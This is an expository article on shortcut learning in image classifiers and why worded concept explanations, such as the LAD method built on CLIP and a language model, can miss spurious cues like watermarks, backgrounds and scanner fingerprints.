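# Spurious cues that worded explanations of image classifiers leave out, and how concept-based methods look for them

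## Shortcuts, concepts and worded explanations

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "arthritis" and "no arthritis". It learns its rules from labelled examples, including some rules that its developers neither wanted nor noticed. That is one reason people ask for explanations of what a classifier does. Many of these explanations now come in words, either as a list of named properties or as a few sentences that give a reason. Such an explanation can sound right and still leave out the property that decided the answer.

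Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who builds detectors of knee arthritis and is given a finished network due to go into a hospital. The network detects arthritis by a hospital tag in the X-rays, and she doesn't know about the tag. Suppose she asks for an explanation and gets back "narrow joint space, bone spurs, uneven joint surface". That list would look normal to a radiologist and give no one a reason to keep the network out of the hospital.

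### Cues, shortcuts and reliance

A cue is any property of an image that a classifier can use to predict a class. The tag and the width of the gap between the bones are both cues. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a class that exists in the training data but isn't due to the class itself. If most of the arthritis images came from one hospital, that hospital's tag would be correlated with arthritis, even though the tag has no effect on the knee. A shortcut is a decision rule in which a classifier uses a spuriously correlated cue. Shortcuts are therefore properties of the classifier rather than the data, and a data set can contain many spurious correlations that a given classifier never uses.

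Some of these links exist in the world, and others come from the way people collect images. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, give the example of waterbirds, which appear on water more often than landbirds do. A photographer's signature on every waterbird picture is an accident of collection, like the hospital tag. Cleaner sampling can remove the signature but not the link between waterbirds and water.

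High accuracy on test images does not rule out reliance on a spurious cue. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three work equally well on test images from the same source, so the test score does not show which one the network learned. It had learned position, which became clear only when the researchers moved the shapes and its accuracy fell to chance.

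An older name for shortcut learning is Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching for small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when it could not. Other names in the literature include simplicity bias and group robustness. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that researchers who use one name seldom cite those who use another.

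Pfungst's method also gives the meaning of reliance. A classifier relies on a cue if its output changes when someone changes the cue and keeps all else the same. Adebayo and colleagues turn this into a number, the spurious score. For the knee network f it would be

P( f(x with tag) = arthritis, given that f(x without tag) ≠ arthritis ).

The test adds the tag to X-rays that lack it and that the network does not classify as arthritis. The score is the share that the network then classifies as arthritis. Their experiments use planted cues, which experimenters add to the training data so that they know what an audit should find. A network counts as relying on a cue if it scores above 0.85, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every class and every planted cue. The engineer could run this test in an afternoon, but only if she already suspected the tag.

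A high score shows only that the network relies on a cue, which may be one it should rely on. Judging whether a cue is spurious takes someone who knows the field. A tag is easy to judge, but a bright band of bone beside the joint may be a sign of arthritis or a quirk of one hospital's machine, and no statistic computed from the images alone can determine which. The judgment also depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant cue and the bird's own features the spurious one.

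Researchers apply several standards for calling a cue spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews a sample of the literature and finds that very few papers use a formal causal definition. It identifies four working grounds for objecting to a cue: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to carry over to new data, a person would not use it, or its use does harm. All four apply to the hospital tag. Water behind a duck is a harder case, spurious only if the task is to judge the bird itself, because it carries over fairly well to new data and birdwatchers use it too.

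### The parts of a classifier, and the models that supply words

Most methods for explaining a classifier split it in two. In the notation of Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, an encoder turns the image into activations: a coarse grid laid over the image, with p numbers at each place in the grid. Averaging over the grid leaves p numbers for the whole image, a = (a₁, …, aₚ). The final layer then computes one score for each class c as a weighted sum,

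s_c = w_c · a + b_c,

where w_c is the list of weights for that class and b_c a constant. The class with the highest score is the answer. In the knee network, the presence of a tag raises some of the activations, and the weights for "arthritis" turn that rise into a higher score.

A concept is a property that people can recognise, such as "striped" or "on water", used as a unit of explanation. A concept vector v is a direction in activation space that represents a concept. The concept's effect on a class score can be calculated because the final layer takes a weighted sum of the averaged activations. Moving these activations a distance t along v changes the score of class c by exactly t(w_c · v), where w_c is the vector of final-layer weights for class c.

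Activations have no names of their own, and four kinds of model commonly supply the words.

- CLIP places images and texts in one space, so that their similarity can serve as a score. As *Generative Models* (2026) describes the training, each batch holds N images with their N texts, and the two encoders learn to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of all the mismatched ones.
- A captioner takes an image and produces a short description of it.
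- A language model produces text from text. Akash and colleagues have one propose 25 short phrases for each class (for "cat", these might include "pointy ears" and "whiskers"), which become the concept vocabulary, the fixed list of words or phrases that an explanation may use.
- A vision-language model, or VLM, takes images and text together and answers in text. It can do the classifying itself as well as the explaining.

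None of these models has any view of the knee network's activations unless someone builds the connection.

### Where, what and why

A heatmap colours the regions of an image that most affected a class score. On the knee X-ray, a highlighted tag would be hard to miss, but many cues share a region with other features. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports that heatmaps for bird species usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so the maps look almost the same. Colour, texture and beak shape all lie in that region, and the heatmap doesn't show which of them affected the score.

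A concept explanation identifies the concepts a classifier picked up and gives each one a weight. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a standard network classified as "shovel". The heatmap does little to explain why. The CRAFT method finds the two concepts that contributed most to the answer, which look like "dirt" and "ski pants". People tend to wear ski pants when they shovel snow off a driveway. The method returns example crops of images, and a person has to name the concepts. Akash and colleagues attach names from the start, so the explanation for an electric guitar lists concepts such as "maple neck" and "tuning pegs", each with its own heatmap and its share in reconstructing the activations.

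*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes a free-text explanation from a vision-language model asked whether a bird was a waterbird or a landbird. The text mentions yellow flowers and a flight over land, raises the possibility that habitat is the key, returns to the instruction to go by the bird itself, and ends by giving the long pointed beak and long narrow wings as reasons for "waterbird". It assigns no weights to these cues, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the beak or the scenery led to the answer, even though it reads like careful thought.

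### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible if it sounds reasonable to people and faithful if it states what the classifier used. These definitions follow Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who warn against confusing the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. One of their examples is a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations written by people. This training rewards plausible text but does not tie it to the model's actual process. They argue that when the stakes are high, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. The engineer's list of joint space and bone spurs is an explanation of this kind, and an implausible list with "letters in the corner" at the top would have helped her far more.

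Language models make this more pressing because they are very good at sounding reasonable. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on their explanations of their own answers has mostly measured plausibility, and that how to measure faithfulness remains an open problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still draws this distinction. It treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, and adds that a check on an explanation is useful only if the explanation could fail it. Degree matters particularly for spurious cues, because an explanation can correctly name three cues that a classifier uses and still omit a fourth.

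### Waterbirds

Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from one data set. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Classifying by background alone would therefore get 95% of the training images right, but only half of the test images, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

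The two bird classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Each group is a slice, a subset of images that share a property and on which accuracy may differ from the rest. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and cue. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the usual way reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

Such a network still learns about birds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network whose worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when the birds were shown on plain grey. The network used both the bird and the background, so an explanation that named only beaks and wings would have been partly faithful, and therefore harder to catch than one that was entirely wrong. Their remedy, a form of group-robust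 retraining, keeps the encoder and retrains only the final layer on a small set of images in which all four groups are equally common.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the procedure and reported the accuracy for every group. The table shows these accuracies beside the training counts from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

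| Group | Training images | Accuracy, usual training | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.5% | 95.1% |

The network with the usual training averages 91.2% on the balanced test set. If the same four accuracies are weighted by the size of the training groups, as they would be in a test set drawn from the same source, the average is about 98%, which almost hides the failure on waterbirds over land. Some labels are also wrong, and newer work such as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a corrected version of the dataset.

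A larger limitation of worst-group accuracy for an auditor is that each image must already be labelled for the cue. Waterbirds has these labels because the researchers chose the backgrounds. Delzer and Bender found that the need for such labels makes many correction methods hard to use on other datasets, since labelling by hand is often infeasible. People also can't label a cue they haven't thought of, such as an unsuspected tag in X-rays.

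### The order of an audit

The engineer therefore starts by listing the cues she has reason to expect, such as hospital tags, and testing each one. She then searches the network for other cues. A search usually returns a direction in the activations or a set of similar images, so she has to give the result a name that a radiologist would recognise. Next, she refines the explanation by adding what it lacked and removing what the network does not use. Finally, she confirms each remaining cue by changing only that cue in the images and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

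## Cues that image classifiers have been shown to use

An auditor can start a list of suspected cues with the documented cases. Some cues are easier to put into words than others, which affects what kind of audit can find them. Anyone could write down "copyright tag" or "snow" in advance and test it. The noise pattern of a particular scanner has no everyday name, so the list will lack it unless a specialist happens to add it.

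### Marks and small objects

A well-known cue is a copyright tag on pictures of horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, reported a classifier that used the tag to recognise horses in Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs for a public competition. The organisers had gathered the pictures automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures often carried the tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the competitors noticed the tag for many years.

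One reason may be that most pictures did not have the tag. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that about 20% of the images had it, and uses a planted watermark to show how little such a cue can affect accuracy. The researchers trained networks to tell horses from zebras, varying the share of training images that had the watermark. When 25% had it, the watermark already ranked about 2.3 on average in influence among twelve image regions, yet it changed accuracy by only 3.6 points. At higher shares the change grew to 50 points, because the network then answered "zebra" whenever the watermark was present and "horse" otherwise.

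Many image classifiers learn from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed that many training pictures in the "carton" (cardboard box) class have a line of Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or someone to contact there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set, which researchers hold back to measure accuracy, has such a line. ResNet-50, a standard network, got 48% of those validation pictures right, compared with 76% across all classes.

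ImageNet-W tests for reliance on a watermark by adding half-transparent Chinese text to the centre of every ImageNet validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across all the models tested was 10.7 points. Accuracy on cartons rose, however. ResNet-50 gained 40 points on that class, which means it recognised 20 more of the 50 carton images. Only the watermark changed between the two tests, so these results show reliance in the strict sense.

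The characters did not have to match those in the training pictures. With the English word "shortcut" in place of the Chinese text, ResNet-50 lost about 6 points instead of 27. A name for this cue should therefore be narrower than "text" but broader than "name of a carton factory".

The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by about 7.6 points, much less than accuracy fell, so cartons explain only part of the drop. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) looked for other classes that respond to the characters. They added seven random symbols (Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters, or digits) to each of 998 ImageNet pictures. For each class in 20 networks, they measured how reliably the class's score separated the marked pictures from the clean ones. Latin letters mostly raised the scores of classes associated with text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese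 characters had a much stronger effect and raised the scores of "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no natural link to writing. Some other classes reliably scored lower when the characters were present.

In GoogLeNet, an older network, 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to the characters. This sensitivity does not always change the network's answer, because a class score can rise without becoming the highest. But the units just before the final layer also respond to the characters. Developers often reuse those layers for new tasks, so a classifier built for a different task can inherit the sensitivity.

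Newer training has reduced the problem but not removed it. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the class names, so it needs no ImageNet labels, but Li and colleagues still found a rise of 12 to 16 points on cartons. They also found the same kind of watermark on carton pictures in LAION, a huge web collection that developers use to train some CLIP models.

*Inhibited Self-Attention* (van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi, 2026) gives the most recent figures, for small vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how much weight, or attention, each patch should give to every other. The paper's variant subtracts a second set of weights, largest for the patches that match worst, to push attention off the background. The share of the strongest attention that fell on the object rose by more than 25 percentage points,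 but the table shows that this had little effect on the models' use of the watermark.

| Model | Tested by | Accuracy without watermark | Points lost with watermark | Rise in carton accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Li and colleagues | 76.1% | 26.7 | 40 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/32 | Li and colleagues | 75.9% | 8.7 | 34 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | Li and colleagues | 77.9% | 3.6 | 16 |
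| Vision transformer, ViT-S/16 | van der Wal and colleagues | 78.9% | 10.0 | 28.7 |
| The same with inhibited attention | van der Wal and colleagues | 79.0% | 9.3 | 27.0 |

The difference between the last two rows is smaller than the variation between training runs, which was ±6.4 points for the ordinary model's carton figure. The difference is probably small because the watermark runs across the middle of the picture, often over the object, so a network can attend to the object and the characters at once.

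*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes a watermark of the photo agency iStockphoto on many training pictures of the class "granny smith", a green apple. The researchers came across the watermark when they altered images so that a classifier would label them "granny smith". When they added it to test images, the classifier more often gave that label to images without apples.

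In medicine, Bykov and colleagues point to pen markings in images used to detect skin cancer. Li and colleagues mention COVID-diagnosis models that performed much worse once researchers removed cues such as hospital tags, so the knee network's use of a tag is not unusual.

Text in an image can also name a class. *SwordBench* (2026) lays transparent class names over photographs, such as the word "church" over a picture of something else, and tests the effect on classifiers built on CLIP and two other recent encoders. The classifiers were trained on images that carried the name of their own class, which made them more sensitive to the text. This planted cue is useful for checking a method, but it does not show how much such classifiers would rely on text without this training.

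### Scenes

Background scenes are also cues that are easy to name. The usual example is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the image. It does well on its own test set, but it fails elsewhere because, as *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* notes, both animals also live where there is no snow.

It is harder to change only the scene, because cutting out an animal and pasting it onto another background leaves traces. The ImageNet-9 tests therefore compare two sets of pasted pictures. In one set, the new background comes from a picture of the same class, and in the other, it comes from a picture of a random class. Both sets contain traces of pasting, so the difference in accuracy, about 5 points for a standard ResNet-50, comes from the background.

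CLIP learned from captioned web pictures and may have picked up other links between animals and places. To look for them, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built the CounterAnimal dataset from photographs on iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal, threw out unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand as "snow", "grass", "sky" and so on. They then ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate in an easy group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate in a hard group. CounterAnimal has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

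The CLIP model's accuracy at recognising animals varied with the background. It recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. The next table gives the averages for this model and several others.

| Model | Easy group | Hard group | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to build the set | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
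| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained by OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, trained on filtered data | 88.6% | 79.1% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ConvNext-L, trained on ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet classifiers are more robust to these cues than CLIP models are. But they chose the photographs based on CLIP's mistakes, so some of that advantage comes from how the test was built. The advantage is also modest between models that do equally well on the easy group. ConvNext-L and the CLIP model trained on filtered data score within a point of each other on that group, and their drops differ by less than 2 points. Larger CLIP models and models trained on carefully filtered data had smaller drops, while simply adding more data did little.

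They also tested two early vision-language models, with 20 candidate names per photograph instead of 1,000. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 40.1% to 30.1%, and MiniGPT4 from 48.0% to 39.7%. Both models are small and old by today's standards, so these results are weak evidence about current vision-language models.

One experiment fine-tuned CLIP on captioned pictures made so that each class usually appeared on a background of one particular colour. Some captions named only the object, and others also named the background colour. Neither kind made CLIP noticeably more robust than ordinary training on class labels. The fuller captions should have helped if CLIP had only lacked information about which part of the picture was background.

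Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi argue in *Concept Regions Matter* that a drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal's hard photographs does not prove that a classifier relies on the background, because those photographs may differ from the easy ones in other ways, such as the animal's pose or size. Flamingos, for example, stand differently in the two groups. A correct answer doesn't prove that a classifier used the animal either, since CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a small bird that lives along streams, by the water around it.

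One test for separating the causes of CLIP's errors groups similar patches of an image, blocks CLIP's attention to one group at a time and records how much the match with the class name falls. An error counts as background-driven if the patches that mattered for the wrong answer lie mostly on the background. For errors that come from the object, a language model judges whether the right and wrong classes look alike, as cheetahs and jaguars do.

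CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, which amounts to about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones. Background errors therefore account for about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two groups' error rates. Confusion between similar animals was far more common, at 60.4% of errors.

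This is a strong reason not to read CounterAnimal's accuracy drops as a measure of reliance on the background, but the new count probably understates it. Suppose CLIP recognises a polar bear partly by the snow. On grass, without that cue, it picks a similar animal, with its attention on the fur. The test would count this as a confusion between similar animals, although CLIP would have been right with snow behind the bear. Changing the background behind the same animal would test for this directly.

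Agarwal and colleagues built a data set, COVAR, by taking 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and having an image-editing model put each object into 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. This produced 33,000 images. Eleven further versions of each, with changes such as a smaller object, a different viewpoint or a flip, bring the total to 396,000. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Three classes lost little or nothing, while three others lost more than 50 points.

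The background caused 15.6% of the errors on these images, more than twice the share on CounterAnimal. Some of the 23.8 points may still come from the editing, because the edited images are compared with untouched photographs, whereas both sets of images in the ImageNet-9 comparison are pasted.

The researchers tested 18 versions of CLIP and its relative SigLIP on COVAR. The best model overall got 65.2% right on the new backgrounds, and the background caused 15.9% of its errors. When the object was also smaller, its accuracy fell to 39.3% and the background's share of the errors rose to 30.4%. One version of the newer SigLIP 2 did about as well on the new backgrounds, at 64.9%, but when the object was also smaller, the background caused 39.3% of its errors. An auditor who tests whether a classifier relies on the scene should therefore include pictures in which the object is small.

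### Two surveys of ImageNet

Each of these cases began when someone noticed something, so they don't show how many similar cues ImageNet contains. Two surveys tried to count them by asking people what they saw in the activations just before the final layer. Both used a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its images, because amplifying one of its activations in a picture can produce something people recognise, whereas an ordinary network usually produces noise.

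Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, studied 232 classes, including those on which several networks did best and worst. For each class c, they kept the five activations with the highest average contribution to the class score, 1,160 in total. An activation's contribution is the weight w_cj times the mean of activation a_j over the images that the network assigned to c. Five online workers reviewed each activation, using the five images that activated it most, heatmaps, and versions of the images that amplified it. They decided whether it corresponded to the main object, a separate object or the background. A majority chose a separate object or the background for 160 activations, spread over 93 classes. One of these cues was fingers, for the class "band aid".

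They then marked the relevant regions on 52,521 images, so that anyone can add noise to a region and measure how much accuracy a classifier loses. In four standard networks of the time, the loss did not differ significantly between noise on the object and noise on the spurious regions. For "drake", a male duck, noise on any of the spurious regions lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 points, while noise on parts of the duck lowered it by less than 5.

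In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) applied a stricter standard to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They call a spurious cue harmful if it is enough to make a classifier predict a class when no object of that class is in the picture. Their example is a bird feeder, which is fully visible in 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds. ImageNet classifiers label a feeder with no bird "hummingbird", and do the same for a feeder with bees on it, even though "bee" is also a class.

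Their method splits a class score into parts. For an image x, let ψ(x) be the list of contributions w_cj a_j, which add up to the score apart from the constant b_c. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most, gives directions v₁, v₂ and so on for the training images of class c. The part of the score that belongs to direction l is

α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ((ψ(x) − ψ̄) · v_l),

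where ψ̄ is the class average. The score is exactly the sum of these parts plus a constant. A direction can capture a cue that appears in only some pictures of the class, as the feeder does.

For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed it to make α_l as large as possible. For each class, they kept the ten directions whose images the network most confidently assigned to that class. One researcher then judged these directions, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total, and a second person checked the findings. The two agreed on 322 spurious cues in 233 classes. To confirm cues, the team looked for real pictures that showed the cue without the object, and four ImageNet classifiers made the expected mistakes on them.

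The surveys found spurious cues in 40% and 23% of the classes they covered. These rates are not comparable, since Singla and Feizi's workers counted any separate object or background, while the later survey looked for cues that could trigger the class on their own. Both rates are also minimums, because people saw only the top five or ten candidates for each class and had to be able to see what the cue was. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their approach may miss signals that have no location in the image.

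### Diffuse signals

Texture is spread over the whole picture, although people have words for some textures, such as "furry". Researchers test whether classifiers rely on it with Stylized ImageNet, which repaints photographs in the style of other images, replacing their texture but roughly keeping their shapes. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy is about 69 points lower on these images. The objection to CounterAnimal applies here too, because repainting removes fine detail as well as texture, and the drop alone can't show which loss caused it.

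In medicine, diffuse signals often come from the equipment or the place where an image was taken. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that did badly at new hospitals because it had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Differences between scanners are a known problem in X-ray and magnetic resonance imaging, and a 2026 study shows how slight they can be.

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and detects the sound they produce. It can show, for example, how much oxygen the blood carries. The team examined four machines of the same model and found that each left its own fingerprint on its images. The machines differed in sensor noise and in laser energy at different wavelengths. One produced extensive rings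 of noise and pronounced streaks from broken sensors, and in another every eighth sensor responded slightly too early.

The team corrected these faults as well as they could and then trained networks to tell which of two machines had taken a patient's image. The networks separated the machines perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. AUROC is the chance that a network ranks a random image from one machine above a random image from the other, so guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers cut the images down to patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the original area, the AUROC was still 0.98 with all wavelengths and 0.74 with only one. No single region held the cue, so a heatmap would have had no particular area to highlight.

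A network that can identify the machine doesn't necessarily use that information to diagnose disease. To test whether it does, the researchers trained classifiers to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. Health and machine were moderately correlated in one training set (−0.5, where 0 means no link and ±1 a perfect one) and unrelated in another. The classifier trained on the correlated set did well only on test images with the same link, and got steadily worse as the link weakened and reversed. It tended to label images from one machine "diseased" and images from the other "healthy". The share of healthy people it correctly labelled healthy differed by 50 percentage points between the machines. The classifier trained on the unrelated set performed about equally well on images from both machines.

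These results are stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the machine than a drop in accuracy on another hospital's images would be, because the researchers controlled the link between machine and disease and the errors changed with it. This required knowing which machine had taken each image. A doctor who saw only the corrected images would have had no reason to suspect the machine and no word for what the classifier had detected.

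## How a concept explanation built from words loses a cue

Many concept explanations draw on a fixed list of phrases. A cue missing from the list can't appear in the explanation under its own name, though it may appear under another. Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), a 2026 method by Akash and colleagues, is a good example to trace from input to output because it leaves the classifier unchanged. ImageNet's "carton" class, with its watermark of Chinese characters, is a useful test case.

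### Choosing the phrases

LAD starts by giving a language model, gpt-4o-mini, the name of a class and no images. Akash and colleagues ask the model for exactly 25 phrases of two or three words, each describing something visible. The phrases can describe parts, textures, shapes, contexts or actions, but they cannot include the class name, its synonyms or generic words such as "object", "scene" and "photo".

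LAD's prompt allows contexts, so its concepts can include many background cues. For "basketball" they include "crowd in the background" and "court floor line", and for "ambulance" they include "urban street setting" and "paramedics nearby". An auditor who suspected that a classifier recognises basketballs by the crowd could find that cue in the explanation.

People associate crowds with basketball, but the word "carton" doesn't suggest Chinese characters. The characters are there because of how people collected the images, as is the copyright tag on the horses. A language model that sees only the class name is unlikely to propose the characters or the tag, and even less likely to propose the noise pattern of a particular scanner. This step should therefore lose mainly the cues that come from how the images were collected. That is an inference from the prompt, as Akash and colleagues didn't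 measure how often their lists miss a cue.

Two filters then shorten the list. One filters by wording, removing phrases of the wrong length, generic terms, repeats and phrases that contain the class name. If the language model had produced "carton factory name", this filter would probably have deleted it. The filter makes exceptions for phrases that include a word for a colour, part, material or similar attribute, and some class names get through, as in "ambulance text" for the class "ambulance".

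The other filter averages CLIP's representations of up to 100 images of the class and ranks the phrases by their similarity to that average. It then goes down the ranking and keeps a phrase only if its similarity to every phrase already kept is below 0.80. If fewer than 25 phrases remain, the language model proposes more.

Averaging puts rare cues at a disadvantage. A phrase's similarity to the average image equals the average of its similarities to the individual images. If only a fifth of the horse pictures have a copyright tag, their extra similarity to the phrase "copyright tag" raises its score by only a fifth as much as if they all had one. The phrase may then be left out because 25 others rank above it. The 0.80 limit could also remove "printed characters" for being too similar to "printed label", which sounds like a normal part of a carton.

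### Scoring the phrases with CLIP

LAD next estimates where each phrase applies. For ImageNet, it makes 49 copies of each image, each with a thin red circle around a different point on a 7 by 7 grid. CLIP scores how similar each copy is to the text "a photo of" followed by each phrase. The scores go into a table S, with a row for every location in every image and a column for every phrase.

CLIP processes the whole picture each time, so a score can reflect things outside the circle, or even things that aren't in the picture. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) used whole images without circles to test concepts such as a bird's tail. They compared three sets: images of a class in which the concept is visible, images of the same class in which it is hidden, and images of another class that lacks it.

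On bird photographs, the average score was 15.58 with the concept visible, 15.61 with it hidden, and 12.73 for the other class. CLIP's score therefore reflected the kind of bird, and hardly at all whether the part was visible. The images without the concept got the higher average score in 50% of the bird comparisons, which is no better than chance, and in 40% of those on ImageNet and on photographs of monuments.

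Scores for related concepts also tend to rise together. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) found that CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" were strongly correlated, so "tail" scored high even for pictures of a cat's face. In LAD, the "box edges" column may therefore be high for almost any picture of a carton, whether or not the edges are visible. The column would then also correlate with anything else common in carton pictures, including the watermark.

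Using CLIP itself as the classifier gives further evidence of how well it handles short phrases. In a popular approach, a language model describes each class, and CLIP compares the image with texts that join the class name to a description, like "strawberry, which has seeds". The best-matching class is the answer, and its descriptions are given as the reasons. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, tested how much the descriptions contribute. A small CLIP model got 55.3% of ImageNet images right with the class names alone, 59.5% with names and descriptions, and 15.5% with the descriptions alone.

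Earlier studies had found the same pattern. *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models for Object Recognition* (2023) reports a drop of up to 40.5 points on a newer version of ImageNet when the class names are removed, roughly ten times the drop from removing or changing the adjectives. *Real Classification by Description* (2024) reports large drops on six datasets of similar-looking classes. It also tested whether CLIP could recognise the shape of a bird's beak. CLIP scored 0.15, compared with 0.16 for guessing and 0.76 for a version of GPT-4 that takes images.

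An accuracy of 15.5% is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so CLIP does get some information from the descriptions. But a reader who sees "has seeds" beside the answer "strawberry" has little reason to think that the seeds led to that answer.

The problem arises partly because the language model is never given the images. It describes strawberries as red, but every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, is colourless. When Gare and colleagues used ImageNet's training images to choose five descriptions per class from the same pool, accuracy without class names rose from 15.5% to 19.4%. With a larger pool, it reached 23.8%. Using the images evidently helps, but this method too can select only phrases already in the pool.

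LAD keeps class names out of its phrases, so its explanations can't rely on those names the way CLIP's answers do. However, the phrases come from the class name alone, and LAD depends on CLIP to score them without that name. LAD uses a different and probably better CLIP model than the one in this test, so the 15.5% figure doesn't directly apply to it.

### Fitting the phrases to the classifier

Nothing so far has involved the classifier. LAD connects it to the earlier steps using a variant of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a method for describing a large table of numbers as a sum of a few recurring patterns.

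Suppose a table A has a row for each of n images and a column for each of p activations, none of them negative. NMF looks for two smaller tables, U with n rows and r columns and W with p rows and r columns, so that

A ≈ UWᵀ, with every entry of U and W at least 0.

Non-negative matrix factorisation chooses U and W to minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the activation matrix A and those of its reconstruction, UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept vector, and U records how much of each concept every image contains. Because no entry of U or W is negative, concepts can add to one another but not cancel out. The user chooses r, the number of concepts. CRAFT works this way, as does FACE (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025), which adds a penalty when the reconstruction changes the classifier's predictions. Both methods produce concepts, or factors,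 without names.

LAD turns the procedure round. It treats each place in an image as a row of A, puts CLIP's scores S where U would be, and keeps them fixed while it learns W:

A ≈ SWᵀ.

This amounts to a regression of the classifier's activations on the 25 phrase scores, with non-negative weights. The concept vector for "box edges" is made of the activations that tend to be high where CLIP gives the phrase a high score.

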